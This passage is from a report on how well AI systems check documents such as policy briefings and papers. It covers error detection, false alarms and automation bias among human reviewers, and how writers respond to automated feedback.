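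There was also a trade-off between hits and false alarms. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 had a hit rate of 69% with 17% false alarms when given the 471-word instruction, and 61% with 3% when given the detailed one of nearly 6,000 words. With the detailed instructions, Gemini raised far more false alarms in machine learning than in astrophysics. The Regulatory Policy Committee similarly struggled to find one level of severity that suited every assessment.

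### What experts thought of the criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Developers have released stronger models since.

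| Reviewer | Criticism is correct | Criticism is correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 36% |

The scientists rejected 14% to 18% of the AI criticisms, more than the judges rejected for most systems in the previous test. The rates from the two tests are not strictly comparable, because the scientists also rejected unclear criticisms. The second column matters more for a writer's time. Even for the best model, four in ten criticisms were wrong, minor or badly supported, and human reviewers did no better on this measure.

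The comparison may make the AI systems look better than they are, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper. The human reviews had a median of seven, and one had 72. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out the trivial ones, although Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter test for AI. But when they later raised the limit from five to 15 for the newer GPT-5.4, the quality of its criticisms held up, according to an AI judge. GPT-5.4 made about seven criticisms per paper, up from fewer than four, and matched 42% of the good human criticisms, up from 27%. A strict limit on flags can therefore make a checker miss more real problems without improving the flags that remain.

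The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed the detail was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because physicists at CERN, the European laboratory where the work was done, keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it.

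AAAI-26 surveyed its reviewers and the senior members who oversee them about the AI reviews. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% said it missed points a human would likely have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and nobody verified the concerns. Biswas and colleagues also report that respondents, including authors, rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues.

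The 13.8% could mean that the extra concerns were mostly minor, or that people paid them little attention. The study by Kim and colleagues slightly supports the first explanation. About a quarter of the AI criticisms in that study had no counterpart in any human review. Experts judged 82% of these correct, about the same as for the other AI criticisms, but gave the top rating for significance to a somewhat smaller share of them.

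### Why missing content is harder to find

Williams (2026), who works in New York's court system, argues in *From Process to Evidence* that reviewing a draft cannot, even in principle, protect against omissions. A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists. But if an AI tool has left out a ruling that binds the court, nothing in the draft points to the gap, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

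I think this is right about some omissions but too strong about others. Some gaps are visible in the text. Any careful reader can see that something is missing if the insulation briefing promises to compare three options but describes only two, or if it gives an annual saving per home without saying how it was calculated.

Other omissions leave no sign in the text, but a checker can find them by comparing the document with a list of required contents. A briefing that recommends a subsidy without mentioning an alternative can read well, but New Zealand's framework requires a set of options, so a checker given that criterion has a reason to look for them. A list might also have helped a checker notice that Litvak's deleted statement about reporting every measure was missing. No system remarked on its absence, but a checker told explicitly to look for such a statement would only have had to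 see whether it was there.

A list can show that the briefing lacks a kind of content, such as contrary evidence, but usually not which particular item is missing. It would not identify, for example, a study from another country that found last year that a similar subsidy had little effect, though a search tool might. Neither a list nor a search will produce an option that nobody has written down, or a reaction from landlords that nobody has predicted. Williams's argument holds for these omissions, and somebody has to redo at least part of the analysis.

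The tests give little evidence of how large each group is. Litvak does not report how many of his 100 errors were deletions, so his results give no hit rate for missing content. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that had a definite location in the text, and only a few involved removing something, such as a qualification. In AbsenceBench, an earlier test that Litvak cites, models received both the original and a shortened version of a document and were asked what was missing. They did badly, so models can overlook an omission even when they have the original to compare against, although newer models may do better.

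Asking a checker to look for omissions also creates a new kind of false alarm, in which it reports that something is missing when it is there. Kim and colleagues collected 260 comments from their experts about weaknesses of the AI reviewers, and 37 concerned this error. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in its climate models, although the paper contained an equation for the correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues think the software loses track of long material because it summarises what it has read to make room for more, and details are lost. An impact assessment with six annexes would cause the same problem.

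Which errors a checker finds also depends on how its checklist is worded. Scott's panel found that New Zealand papers often named the agencies consulted without reporting their views. Those papers would pass a check for whether consultation is covered. To catch the omission, the checklist would need to cover what each agency said and whether the paper responds.

### Combining checkers

How many more errors a second checker finds depends on whether it misses the same ones as the first. Suppose each finds 60% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second finds 60% of what the first missed, and together they find 84%, but if they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing.

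Litvak's results lie between these extremes. The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, 20 more than the best one alone, but running the same model three times found nothing new. If the eleven systems in his ranking had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, based on their individual hit rates. But all eleven missed the same seven of the 100 errors, so they share some weaknesses, and adding a twelfth system of the same kind would probably not help much with those seven.

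Combining systems also produces more flags. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Merging the duplicates would reduce the number considerably, but a writer would still have far more to read than after a single check.

Kim and colleagues found that different AI reviewers make more similar criticisms than different people do. They compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another and counted the pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from different AI models matched, compared with about 3% of pairs from different people. The human reviews were longer, which lowers their figure, because most pairs from two long lists will not match even if the lists have much in common. One AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human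 did. Three AI reviewers together covered 46%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have covered about 61%.

Combining checkers that use different methods seems to help more than combining different brands. In the astrophysics test, Skepthical was the best system at finding citation errors and Claude Code was the best at finding errors in numbers. For both types of error, whether one system caught an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did, so a department would gain a lot by using both. Skepthical checks numbers by comparing them in fixed ways, such as adding up the rows of a table, while Claude Code wrote its own small programs as it worked.

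None of these tests had the same model draft a document and then check it, but their results suggest what to expect. A slip such as two different totals can occur by chance, so a second reading by the same model may catch it. A gap in the model's knowledge will still be there when it checks. If it left regulation out of the insulation briefing because it associates cold homes with subsidies, it is likely to pass a list of subsidies as complete. It may well accept an invented reference as plausible when checking, as it did when drafting.

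The cause need not be favouritism. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for it and found that their judging models were no more generous to reviews written by models from the same company, though the judges were only deciding whether a review had found a planted error. Using another company's model for the check would help somewhat, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss some of the same errors. A program that adds up the table, a search in a library catalogue or a person who knows the housing sector is more likely to find different errors.

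### How far the results apply to policy papers

None of these researchers planted errors in policy papers. The results for contradictory numbers seem the most likely to carry over, because a checker can find the contradictions using only the document. Conflicting costs per home are much like conflicting galaxy counts, though a checker could catch a smaller share of them if the figures are in separate files.

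Citation checking depends more on the subject. With detailed instructions but no access to the sources, GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors in machine learning and only 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the models' better knowledge of machine learning, and partly to the types of error they happened to plant. Research on cold homes in New Zealand is a much smaller field than either, so a model working from memory would probably do badly. Downloading the sources would help with published research, but not with the unpublished evaluations in other agencies' files that officials often cite.

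Missing context is a greater difficulty. The criticism of the CERN paper was accurate but useless because the model lacked information about how that laboratory works. The same problem arises when a policy checker flags a missing option that the minister has already ruled out. Giving the checker her earlier decisions would only partly help, because experienced officials learn much of what they know about what a minister will accept from unrecorded conversations.

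The tests also provide the least evidence about assumptions, which often matter most in a policy paper. Suppose the insulation briefing assumes that 70% of landlords will apply for the subsidy. If only 20% apply, the recommendation could be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Zubeldia and colleagues left out matters of judgement, such as whether a paper's experiments are adequate, because they usually have no agreed answer. The high hit rates in their tests are therefore compatible with the Regulatory Policy Committee's experience that AI could not tell whether an assessment's assumptions were defensible. This weakness may not be permanent, since the experts in Kim and colleagues' study praised the AI reviewers most often for their scrutiny of statistics and methods, which includes questioning what an analysis takes for granted.

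#### Rating the strength of evidence

Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes Policy Atlas, which the British research foundation built to find and summarise evidence on what works. Policy Atlas rates sources, which requires judgement. It does not check drafts, but a checker that assesses how good the evidence in a briefing is would need to rate sources in a similar way.

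Nesta first had a language model give each document up to five stars according to written criteria, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the tool produced them. The model now only classifies each document by type, such as a systematic review, a trial or an expert's opinion, and gives reasons for the classification. Fixed rules then convert the type into a score and, for some types of study, deduct points for a small sample.

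In a test on 90 documents that people had already classified, GPT-5.2 chose the same type for 76.7%. Its accuracy on new documents may be a little lower, because Nesta chose it for doing best on these 90. The tool also reads only the title and abstract, so it cannot detect a flaw that appears only in the full text. A badly run trial can therefore get the same score as a well-run one, unless its sample is small.

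The fixed rules are easier to challenge than a star rating, but someone still had to decide what counts as strong evidence, which Nesta acknowledges varies by subject. In adult social care, interviews with a few people who use a service may be what an official needs, so a penalty for a small sample would make little sense. In education, the same penalty might be too light. A government that applied one such scale to every department's papers would score them consistently, but it would repeatedly misjudge the evidence in some subjects.

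A department can test a checker on its own papers fairly cheaply. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper. Most of the effort is manual, because someone who knows the subject has to plant realistic errors, including omissions and doubtful assumptions, and then judge whether the checker's other flags are false alarms.

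## Whether reviewers check less carefully after an automated check

Automated checkers miss errors and raise false alarms. A reviewer who reads a draft after an automated check may therefore overlook an error because the checker did not flag it, or accept a flag that is wrong.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual definitions of both mistakes in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem that an automated aid did not flag, and a *commission error* when they follow the aid's incorrect advice. These terms describe the reviewer's mistake, not the fault in the document. A reviewer who overlooks a false figure in an unflagged table has made an omission error, even though the figure is wrong rather than missing.

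In policy work, overlooked errors are a greater worry than wrong flags. The writer can see a wrong flag and object to it, but nobody has a reason to look again at an error that wasn't flagged.

### Why a reviewer might find fewer errors

Checking a document is tiring, so a reviewer who believes that software has done part of the work may put in less effort. If so, she would spend less time on the draft and find fewer unflagged errors throughout it. Her detection rate would fall most for errors that take work to find, such as a total that agrees with the text but not with an annex.

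Flags can also redirect a reviewer's attention without reducing her effort. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites an earlier paper on automation that found people pay less attention to whatever a machine is already handling. A reviewer affected this way might take as long as usual, but she would find more errors in and around the flagged passages and fewer elsewhere. Colleagues with the same flags would tend to comment on the same passages.

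A reviewer may also feel that the tool, or the office that bought it, is now responsible for the errors. South Africa's officials seem to have made a similar mistake about their references, even without an automated checker. If this is why reviewers check less carefully, their hit rate should change with their instructions even when the flags stay the same. They would find more errors if their manager told them they were personally responsible for the figures, and fewer if a cover note said the automated check was complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with accountability, the task and the design of the software.

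The last mechanism is that people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, and it doesn't depend on trust in the software. Wolfe and colleagues described this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005 after experiments in which people searched images. If writers in a ministry correct most of their errors before review, a manager who has read ten clean briefings in a row may miss the error in the eleventh, even if she has never heard of the checker. If this is happening, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors as drafts get cleaner, including reviewers who never see any flags. The effect gets stronger as the checker gets better, which is awkward for supporters of early checking.

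Several of these causes could operate at once, and reduced effort and rare errors would both lower the share of errors that reviewers catch across the whole document. Telling the causes apart requires records of how long reviewers spent, where they commented and how many errors they had seen before.

### The decisive measurement

Suppose researchers plant ten errors in a briefing and the checker flags six of them. Some reviewers get the briefing with the flags, and others get it without.

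| | Found, of the six errors the checker flagged | Found, of the four it missed | Found, of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without flags | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Reviewers with flags | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Reviewers who see the checker's flags find 60% of all errors, up from 50% without them. But they find none of the errors that the checker missed, while reviewers without the flags find half of those. The middle column is therefore decisive, because it compares how often reviewers find the errors the checker missed, with and without its flags.

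In this example the flags still help, since four errors remain instead of five. Missing those four matters because they are likely to be faulty assumptions, which a department needs an experienced reviewer to catch. Checkers are good at finding conflicting figures, but the Regulatory Policy Committee's trials suggest that they are poor at judging assumptions. If the writer corrects the six flagged errors before the review, a reviewer who finds none of the other four adds nothing.

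Average accuracy can be even more misleading, because it usually counts every judgement, including each decision to leave a sound passage alone. For example, a draft might have 100 statements, ten of them wrong. Without a checker, a reviewer spots six of the ten errors and wrongly objects to 12 of the 90 sound statements, so she is right about 84 statements. With the checker, she spots five errors and wrongly objects to four sound statements, so she is right about 91. Her accuracy rises by seven percentage points even though she finds fewer errors.

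A low detection rate also needs a baseline before it can show that automation made reviewers less careful. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. That is a poor result for anyone who relies on human review, but it does not show that the AI made the physicians careless, because they might have missed as many errors in messages written by a colleague.

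### Students with a spelling and grammar checker

In 2005, Dennis Galletta and his colleagues published an early experiment on a task close to document checking. They asked 65 university students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the software flagged, five that it missed and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged. The researchers also divided the students into two groups by their scores on the verbal part of a standard admissions test.

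With the software on, both groups corrected more of the errors that it flagged correctly, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones.

The decisive measurement is how well students caught the errors that the software missed. With the software off, the stronger students caught many more of these than the weaker students did. Both groups did worse with it on. The stronger students left about twice as many of these errors in the letter as they had with it off, and did no better than the weaker students. Wrong flags misled both groups about equally, leading students to introduce errors into correct sentences.

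The San Mateo Daily Journal reported totals for the 33 undergraduates in the experiment:

| Verbal score | Average errors without the software | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

These totals are odd because the letter had only 15 test items. They may include mistakes the students introduced, or the newspaper may have counted differently. Either way, the stronger students lost most of their advantage.

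If the same happened in a ministry, relying on the software would do the most damage among its best reviewers, because they would otherwise catch the most errors. A weak reviewer who would have missed a doubtful assumption anyway does no worse when she stops looking for it.

But the students were correcting a stranger's letter, with no consequences if they did it badly, and errors of spelling and grammar are much smaller than a missing option. Word's underlining also appears in the text, where it is hard to ignore, while a policy checker may list its flags separately. The results fit either reduced effort or redirected attention.

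### Developers reviewing code

A more recent experiment did record where reviewers looked and how long they took. It studied code review, in which programmers routinely read each other's code before accepting it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems, ranging from misleading documentation to faulty logic, in 12 short programs. They compared 72 reviews by 29 people, all but one of them working professional developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review written by ChatGPT, and a third from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but told participants that software had generated them.

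ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews could delete, reword or add comments. Their finished reviews identified a median of 50%, the same as reviews that developers wrote unaided.

This comes close to the decisive measurement, but the main comparison does not separate the problems ChatGPT found from those it missed. If the developers who saw ChatGPT's comments kept all the correct ones, they added only about eight percentage points to its 42%, or about one in seven of the problems it had missed. Unaided developers found half of all the problems. If seeing the comments did not make developers less vigilant, the unaided developers must also have found only about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT missed, and nearly all of their finds must have been problems it also found. That seems unlikely, given how differently people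 review the same program.

The calculation is rough because it subtracts an average from a median, and the experiment was small. Tufano and colleagues' statistical model showed practically no difference between the two conditions in the odds of finding a problem, but the margin of error is wide enough that ChatGPT's reviews could have halved or doubled those odds.

Together, the unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines of code and those given ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371, although individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions. Developers who started from the same review mostly focused on the lines it mentioned. They also added fewer points of their own, about five per review compared with nearly eight in an unaided review. Some of that gap doesn't reflect less careful checking, since ChatGPT had already made points that they would have made themselves.

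The developers who were given ChatGPT's comments saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews than the unaided developers. Redirected attention is therefore the best explanation in this experiment, ahead of reduced effort and false reassurance. The developers spent their time reading ChatGPT's comments and checking whether the comments were right.

Developers who received a complete review usually reported all the planted problems, so accepting its list worked well. But developers followed complete and incomplete lists closely, and a reviewer cannot tell from the list itself whether it contains all the problems or 42% of them.

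Policy reviewers may behave differently. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but nobody can try out a housing subsidy before the minister decides on it. The programs in the study were also short, at most 528 lines, and ChatGPT was then using GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. A better model would leave fewer problems for reviewers to find, but they might still not look for the ones that remain.

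### Accepting wrong figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people accept an AI's wrong answers. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement of one year's emissions, presented as the AI's answer, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the statements by hand so that they could control which were wrong.

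Participants corrected 82% of figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column. But they caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though those rules were on the screen the whole time.

Participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures than those who only had to click "incorrect". They caught fewer errors, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. A form that makes reviewers justify every disagreement with the checker but lets them agree with one click could have the same effect.

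People who had expressed more doubt about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected more of the correct ones. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but that is too small an incentive to show much about how an official would act with their reputation at stake.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether early experience increases trust. Half of the participants saw three correct figures at the start and half saw three wrong ones, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, says that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Three tables in one sitting may be too few to show this effect, since a manager who has seen a checker perform well on fifty briefings has much more reason to review its output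 less carefully.

Everyone in this experiment saw an AI answer, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have found without one. The 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules rather than trust in AI. The participants earned £1.95 for the task and were not emissions specialists, so policy reviewers should do better on errors that require knowledge of the subject.

### Law students reviewing default judgments

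The most encouraging results come from a court setting that is similar in many ways to policy review. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side by default, but it should first check that side's papers meet the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases alone, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

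They then built an assistant that reads the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and states whether each requirement is satisfied. It quotes and links to the passages it relies on. A reviewer who sees "satisfied" beside a requirement is in much the same position as one who sees that a briefing has passed its automated check.

In the experiment, 66 law students were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, checking seven requirements per case with a limit of ten minutes. This gave 204 pairs of reviews, one with the assistant and one without. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

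Most of the requirements were satisfied, so accuracy by itself says little about missed defects. There were only 89 real defects in 1,428 requirement checks. The published hit rates imply these counts:

| Requirement | Real defects | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is shown and recent enough | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address is supported by evidence | 19 | 13 | 12 |
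| Request does not exceed the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance is supported by evidence | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of owners of the debt is complete | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Two other requirements | 0 | – | – |
| All seven | 89 | 67 | 75 |

Accuracy improved without a fall in the number of defects found, as the overall hit rate rose from 75% to 84%. But six of the eight extra defects concern a single requirement, and on each of the other four requirements the two groups differed by at most two defects. Worledge and colleagues describe the change on that single requirement as one or two cases too, which is inconsistent with the rates they report. The counts are too small to rule out a modest fall on any one requirement.

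Roughly nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy came from students making fewer false objections. By the same arithmetic, the number of times they rejected a requirement that was satisfied fell from about 145 to fewer than 80. This reduction is valuable to a court, and would be to a ministry whose reviewers raise groundless objections, but it is not evidence that people remained alert to errors.

The time limit may also have favoured the assistant. The study's website automatically marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Students without the assistant worked more slowly, so they may have run out of time more often and missed some defects because they never got to look for them.

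The researchers examined the roughly 100 cases in which the assistant was wrong. Students caught most of its mistakes, but across the requirements they generally judged these items correctly a little less often than students who worked on the same cases without it. So there was some automation bias, but the benefit of the assistant's correct answers outweighed it. The comparison combines defects the assistant missed with false alarms it raised, so it doesn't give the decisive measurement. There were also only 89 defects in total, so the assistant cannot have missed enough of them to settle the question.

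Two features of the design probably kept the students careful. They had to give their own answer for every requirement, so they still paid some attention to unflagged ones. The assistant's quotations also made its answers quick to verify. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI, but they reduce over-reliance when verifying its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Quotations would help a policy reviewer confirm that the insulation briefing and its annex give the same cost per home. They would help less with a missing option, because no quotation can show that the list of options is complete.

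Working reviewers might also differ from law students who spend one evening on an unfamiliar task. The court seems to have been far more lenient than the students. It granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with serious defects. A tool could improve on that record even if it made people somewhat less careful. Staff may come to trust the assistant too much or too little over months of use, and the researchers are planning a year-long study at the court to find out.

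### Reviewers who stay alert

In at least one experiment, reviewers who saw the results of an automated check caught more of the errors it had missed than reviewers who worked without it, which is the opposite of automation bias. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) asked professional translators to mark the errors in machine translations from English into German. Some worked with errors already marked by an AI, which they could keep, remove or add to. The researchers also garbled some passages and made sure that the AI left them unmarked. Translators with the AI's markings caught 71% of these passages, compared with 56% for translators without them.

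One explanation is that examining suggested errors makes people better at noticing others. Another is that it gets them used to marking things. Translations in the AI-assisted condition ended up with more than three times as many marked errors, so translators in both conditions may have noticed the garbled words equally often and differed only in how readily they marked them. The translators' scores support the second explanation. They scored the garbled version lower than the original in 86% of cases without the AI, but in only 76% with it.

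The garbled passages were also much easier to spot than most errors in a policy document. In the published example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ends with the words "squirrels are never", which a reviewer could notice even when reading carelessly.

The translators accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions after it failed, 84% in the document just before a garbled passage and 73% in the one just after. They also made as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning, which is evidence against a gradual loss of vigilance. But both results depend on people noticing that the tool has failed, and if a policy checker wrongly passes an assumption, the mistake may not come to light for years, if ever. The low-prevalence effect also could not have shown up here, because the translators met errors constantly.

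Zouhar and colleagues also found that translators mostly added no marks of their own where the AI had marked nothing. They take this as a sign that the AI had found most of the errors, but we would equally expect this result if the translators had relied on the AI.

### Reviewers who ignore good flags

Some reviewers instead pay too little attention to a useful tool. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Six worked on plain text, and the other 18 saw possible errors highlighted. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negatives. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who didn't.

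Most of them nevertheless said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called the highlights a distraction because so many of them were not real mistakes. Some said they disregarded the software because it missed errors, and checked every sentence themselves. That protects against overlooked errors, but these reviewers get little from the flags and have the extra work of looking past them. Human-factors researchers call disregarding a tool in this way *disuse*, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause it. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 may have been received similarly, since few of those surveyed said the reviews had changed their evaluation of a paper.

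The increase in corrected errors doesn't show that the translators kept checking carefully. One type of highlighting covered all 13 planted errors and the others covered most of them, so the improvement could have come entirely from highlighted errors. Sarti and colleagues don't report separate results for the planted errors that each type of highlighting missed.

Translators working into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while those working into Dutch changed about a third less. Individual habits may explain part of this difference, because each condition had only three translators per language. The researchers suggest that cultural differences may also matter. A government that tested a checker in one department could find that reviewers in another use it differently.

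### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies of people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All of the other four used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. A few studies of experts doing realistic work did find automation bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

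A count like this treats small and large studies alike, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an expert can see when a flag is wrong, and someone who must defend the document later has a reason to look beyond the flags.

Policy reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than the online workers because they are experts doing their own jobs. But the developers in the code experiment were also professionals doing familiar work, and they still focused mainly on the comments in ChatGPT's list. Their expertise helped them judge those comments more than it led them to check the rest of the program. A policy reviewer who receives 30 flags with an hour left before a deadline will have even less time to check the rest of the paper.

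## How writers respond to automated criticism

An error that the checker correctly flags is removed only if the writer fixes it, and a writer who accepts a wrong flag can introduce a new error.

### Four responses to one flag

Suppose a briefing on an insulation subsidy claims that the subsidy will save hospitals $12 million a year, and the checker flags the figure because the briefing gives no evidence for it. If the flag is right, the writer can fix the fault, reword the passage without fixing it, or ignore the flag. If the flag is wrong, the writer may accept it anyway.

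| Response | What the writer does | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the fault | Looks for the source, finds that it supports only $5 million and corrects the figure | A smaller saving, with a reference |
| Rewords the passage | Writes that the scheme "is expected to deliver substantial savings" | A vaguer claim, still without evidence |
| Ignores a correct flag | Leaves the sentence alone | $12 million, with no source |
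| Accepts a wrong flag | Deletes the figure, although the calculation is in an annex that the checker never received | A briefing that has lost one of its best arguments |

When a checker flags a figure that has no source, rewording the sentence can be worse than ignoring the flag. A reviewer who sees "$12 million" may ask where the number came from, but nobody can check "substantial savings." The writer may not mean to hide the missing source, since the new wording looks more cautious.

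Acceptance rates are hard to interpret because accepting a flag sometimes corrects an error, sometimes only changes the wording, and sometimes introduces a new error. Some of the flags that writers reject are also false alarms.

### Comments on peer reviews at ICLR 2025

A large randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, tested how experts respond to automated comments on their own writing. The conference's peer reviewers write reports on submitted papers, and some reports are vague or mistaken. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that commented on these reports before the papers' authors saw them. The reviewers were in the position of a policy writer, because the software was checking text they had written.

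The tool ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. About an hour after a peer reviewer submitted a report, it posted feedback that suggested ways to make vague comments more specific, pointed to parts of the paper that already answered a question, or suggested more polite wording. Most suggestions concerned vagueness, because the designers let the tool report a misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the paper. Peer reviewers could ignore all the suggestions.

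Peer reviewers wrote 44,831 reports on 11,553 papers. The organisers randomly selected about half of the reports for automated feedback, and 18,946 received some. Reviewers later revised 26.6% of those, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so roughly one report in six was revised because of the feedback. A language model compared the old and new versions and estimated that reviewers had adopted just under 18% of the 69,836 suggestions.

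If policy writers acted on only 18% of flags, even a good checker would remove few errors. The best system in Litvak's test found 71% of the planted errors, and correcting 18% of those would remove only about 13% of all the errors in the draft. Policy writers may well act on more flags, since a contradiction between two figures is harder to dismiss than a request for more detail.

#### Whether the reports and decisions improved

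Thakkar and colleagues selected 100 reports from those whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Two AI researchers compared each report before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The result shows that following most of the advice usually made a report better, but not that offering the advice improved reports in general.

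A blog post, *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent*, makes this objection too. It adds that longer reports are not necessarily better, and that the organisers had promised to survey authors and reviewers but included no survey in their paper. Revised reports grew by about 80 words, but across everyone selected for feedback, including those who ignored it, reports grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

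The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one report selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback may still have helped, because better reports could lead a conference to reject more weak papers and accept more strong ones without changing the overall rate. The trial did not test whether the decisions were more often right.

Three of the published examples show how much the word "adopted" can cover:

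- One peer reviewer had complained that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption. When the tool asked why that mattered, the peer reviewer added two earlier works that went beyond the assumption and explained what the authors could learn from them.
- Another had complained that a paper covered too few tasks. The tool offered two sample questions for the authors, and the peer reviewer pasted both into the report word for word.
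- A third had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool pointed out that the paper already gave results for one version, and the peer reviewer asked about a newer version instead.

The first is a real improvement. The second gives the authors more to respond to, but the peer reviewer may not have thought any harder about the paper. The third could be the question the reviewer had in mind all along, or a way to keep an objection the paper had already answered.

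#### How close this is to policy work

The peer reviewers were qualified, had a deadline, and were writing assessments that would influence real decisions. They received the comments before their intended readers saw the text, as writers of a policy draft would.

The tool looked for different faults, though, not false figures or missing options, and a peer reviewer could satisfy most of its requests by adding a sentence or two, with no new analysis. Peer reviewers are also volunteers who assess other people's work. An official has more reason to correct a briefing that carries her name, but her director may want the $12 million left in.

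### Why people ignored the suggestions

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR peer reviewers and interviewed nine. In the survey, 78% said they had intended to revise their reports and 57% said they had done so. The second figure is about twice the revision rate in the trial, so the sample probably contained people who were unusually willing to revise. Most respondents were also students, and 88% were men.

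Nineteen of the reviewers described their changes. Nine had added content such as explanations or examples, six had made their wording clearer and five had given the authors more concrete guidance. Some did more than one. One wrote that he had changed some of the language but none of his decisions. An interviewee recalled that his comments had grown from about 200 words to 250 after he added two or three sentences based on the suggestions. He didn't think the tool was very useful, although it had helped him polish the report.

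Reviewers who didn't revise their reports mostly found the suggestions generic or redundant. One had already told the authors to run another experiment and explained why, so he was right to ignore the tool's suggestion to ask them why they hadn't run it. Others had weaker reasons, including one who blamed laziness.

Timing also mattered, because the comments arrived after the peer reviewers had submitted their reports and several of them considered the work finished. A policy writer who has just sent her briefing to her manager would probably feel the same.

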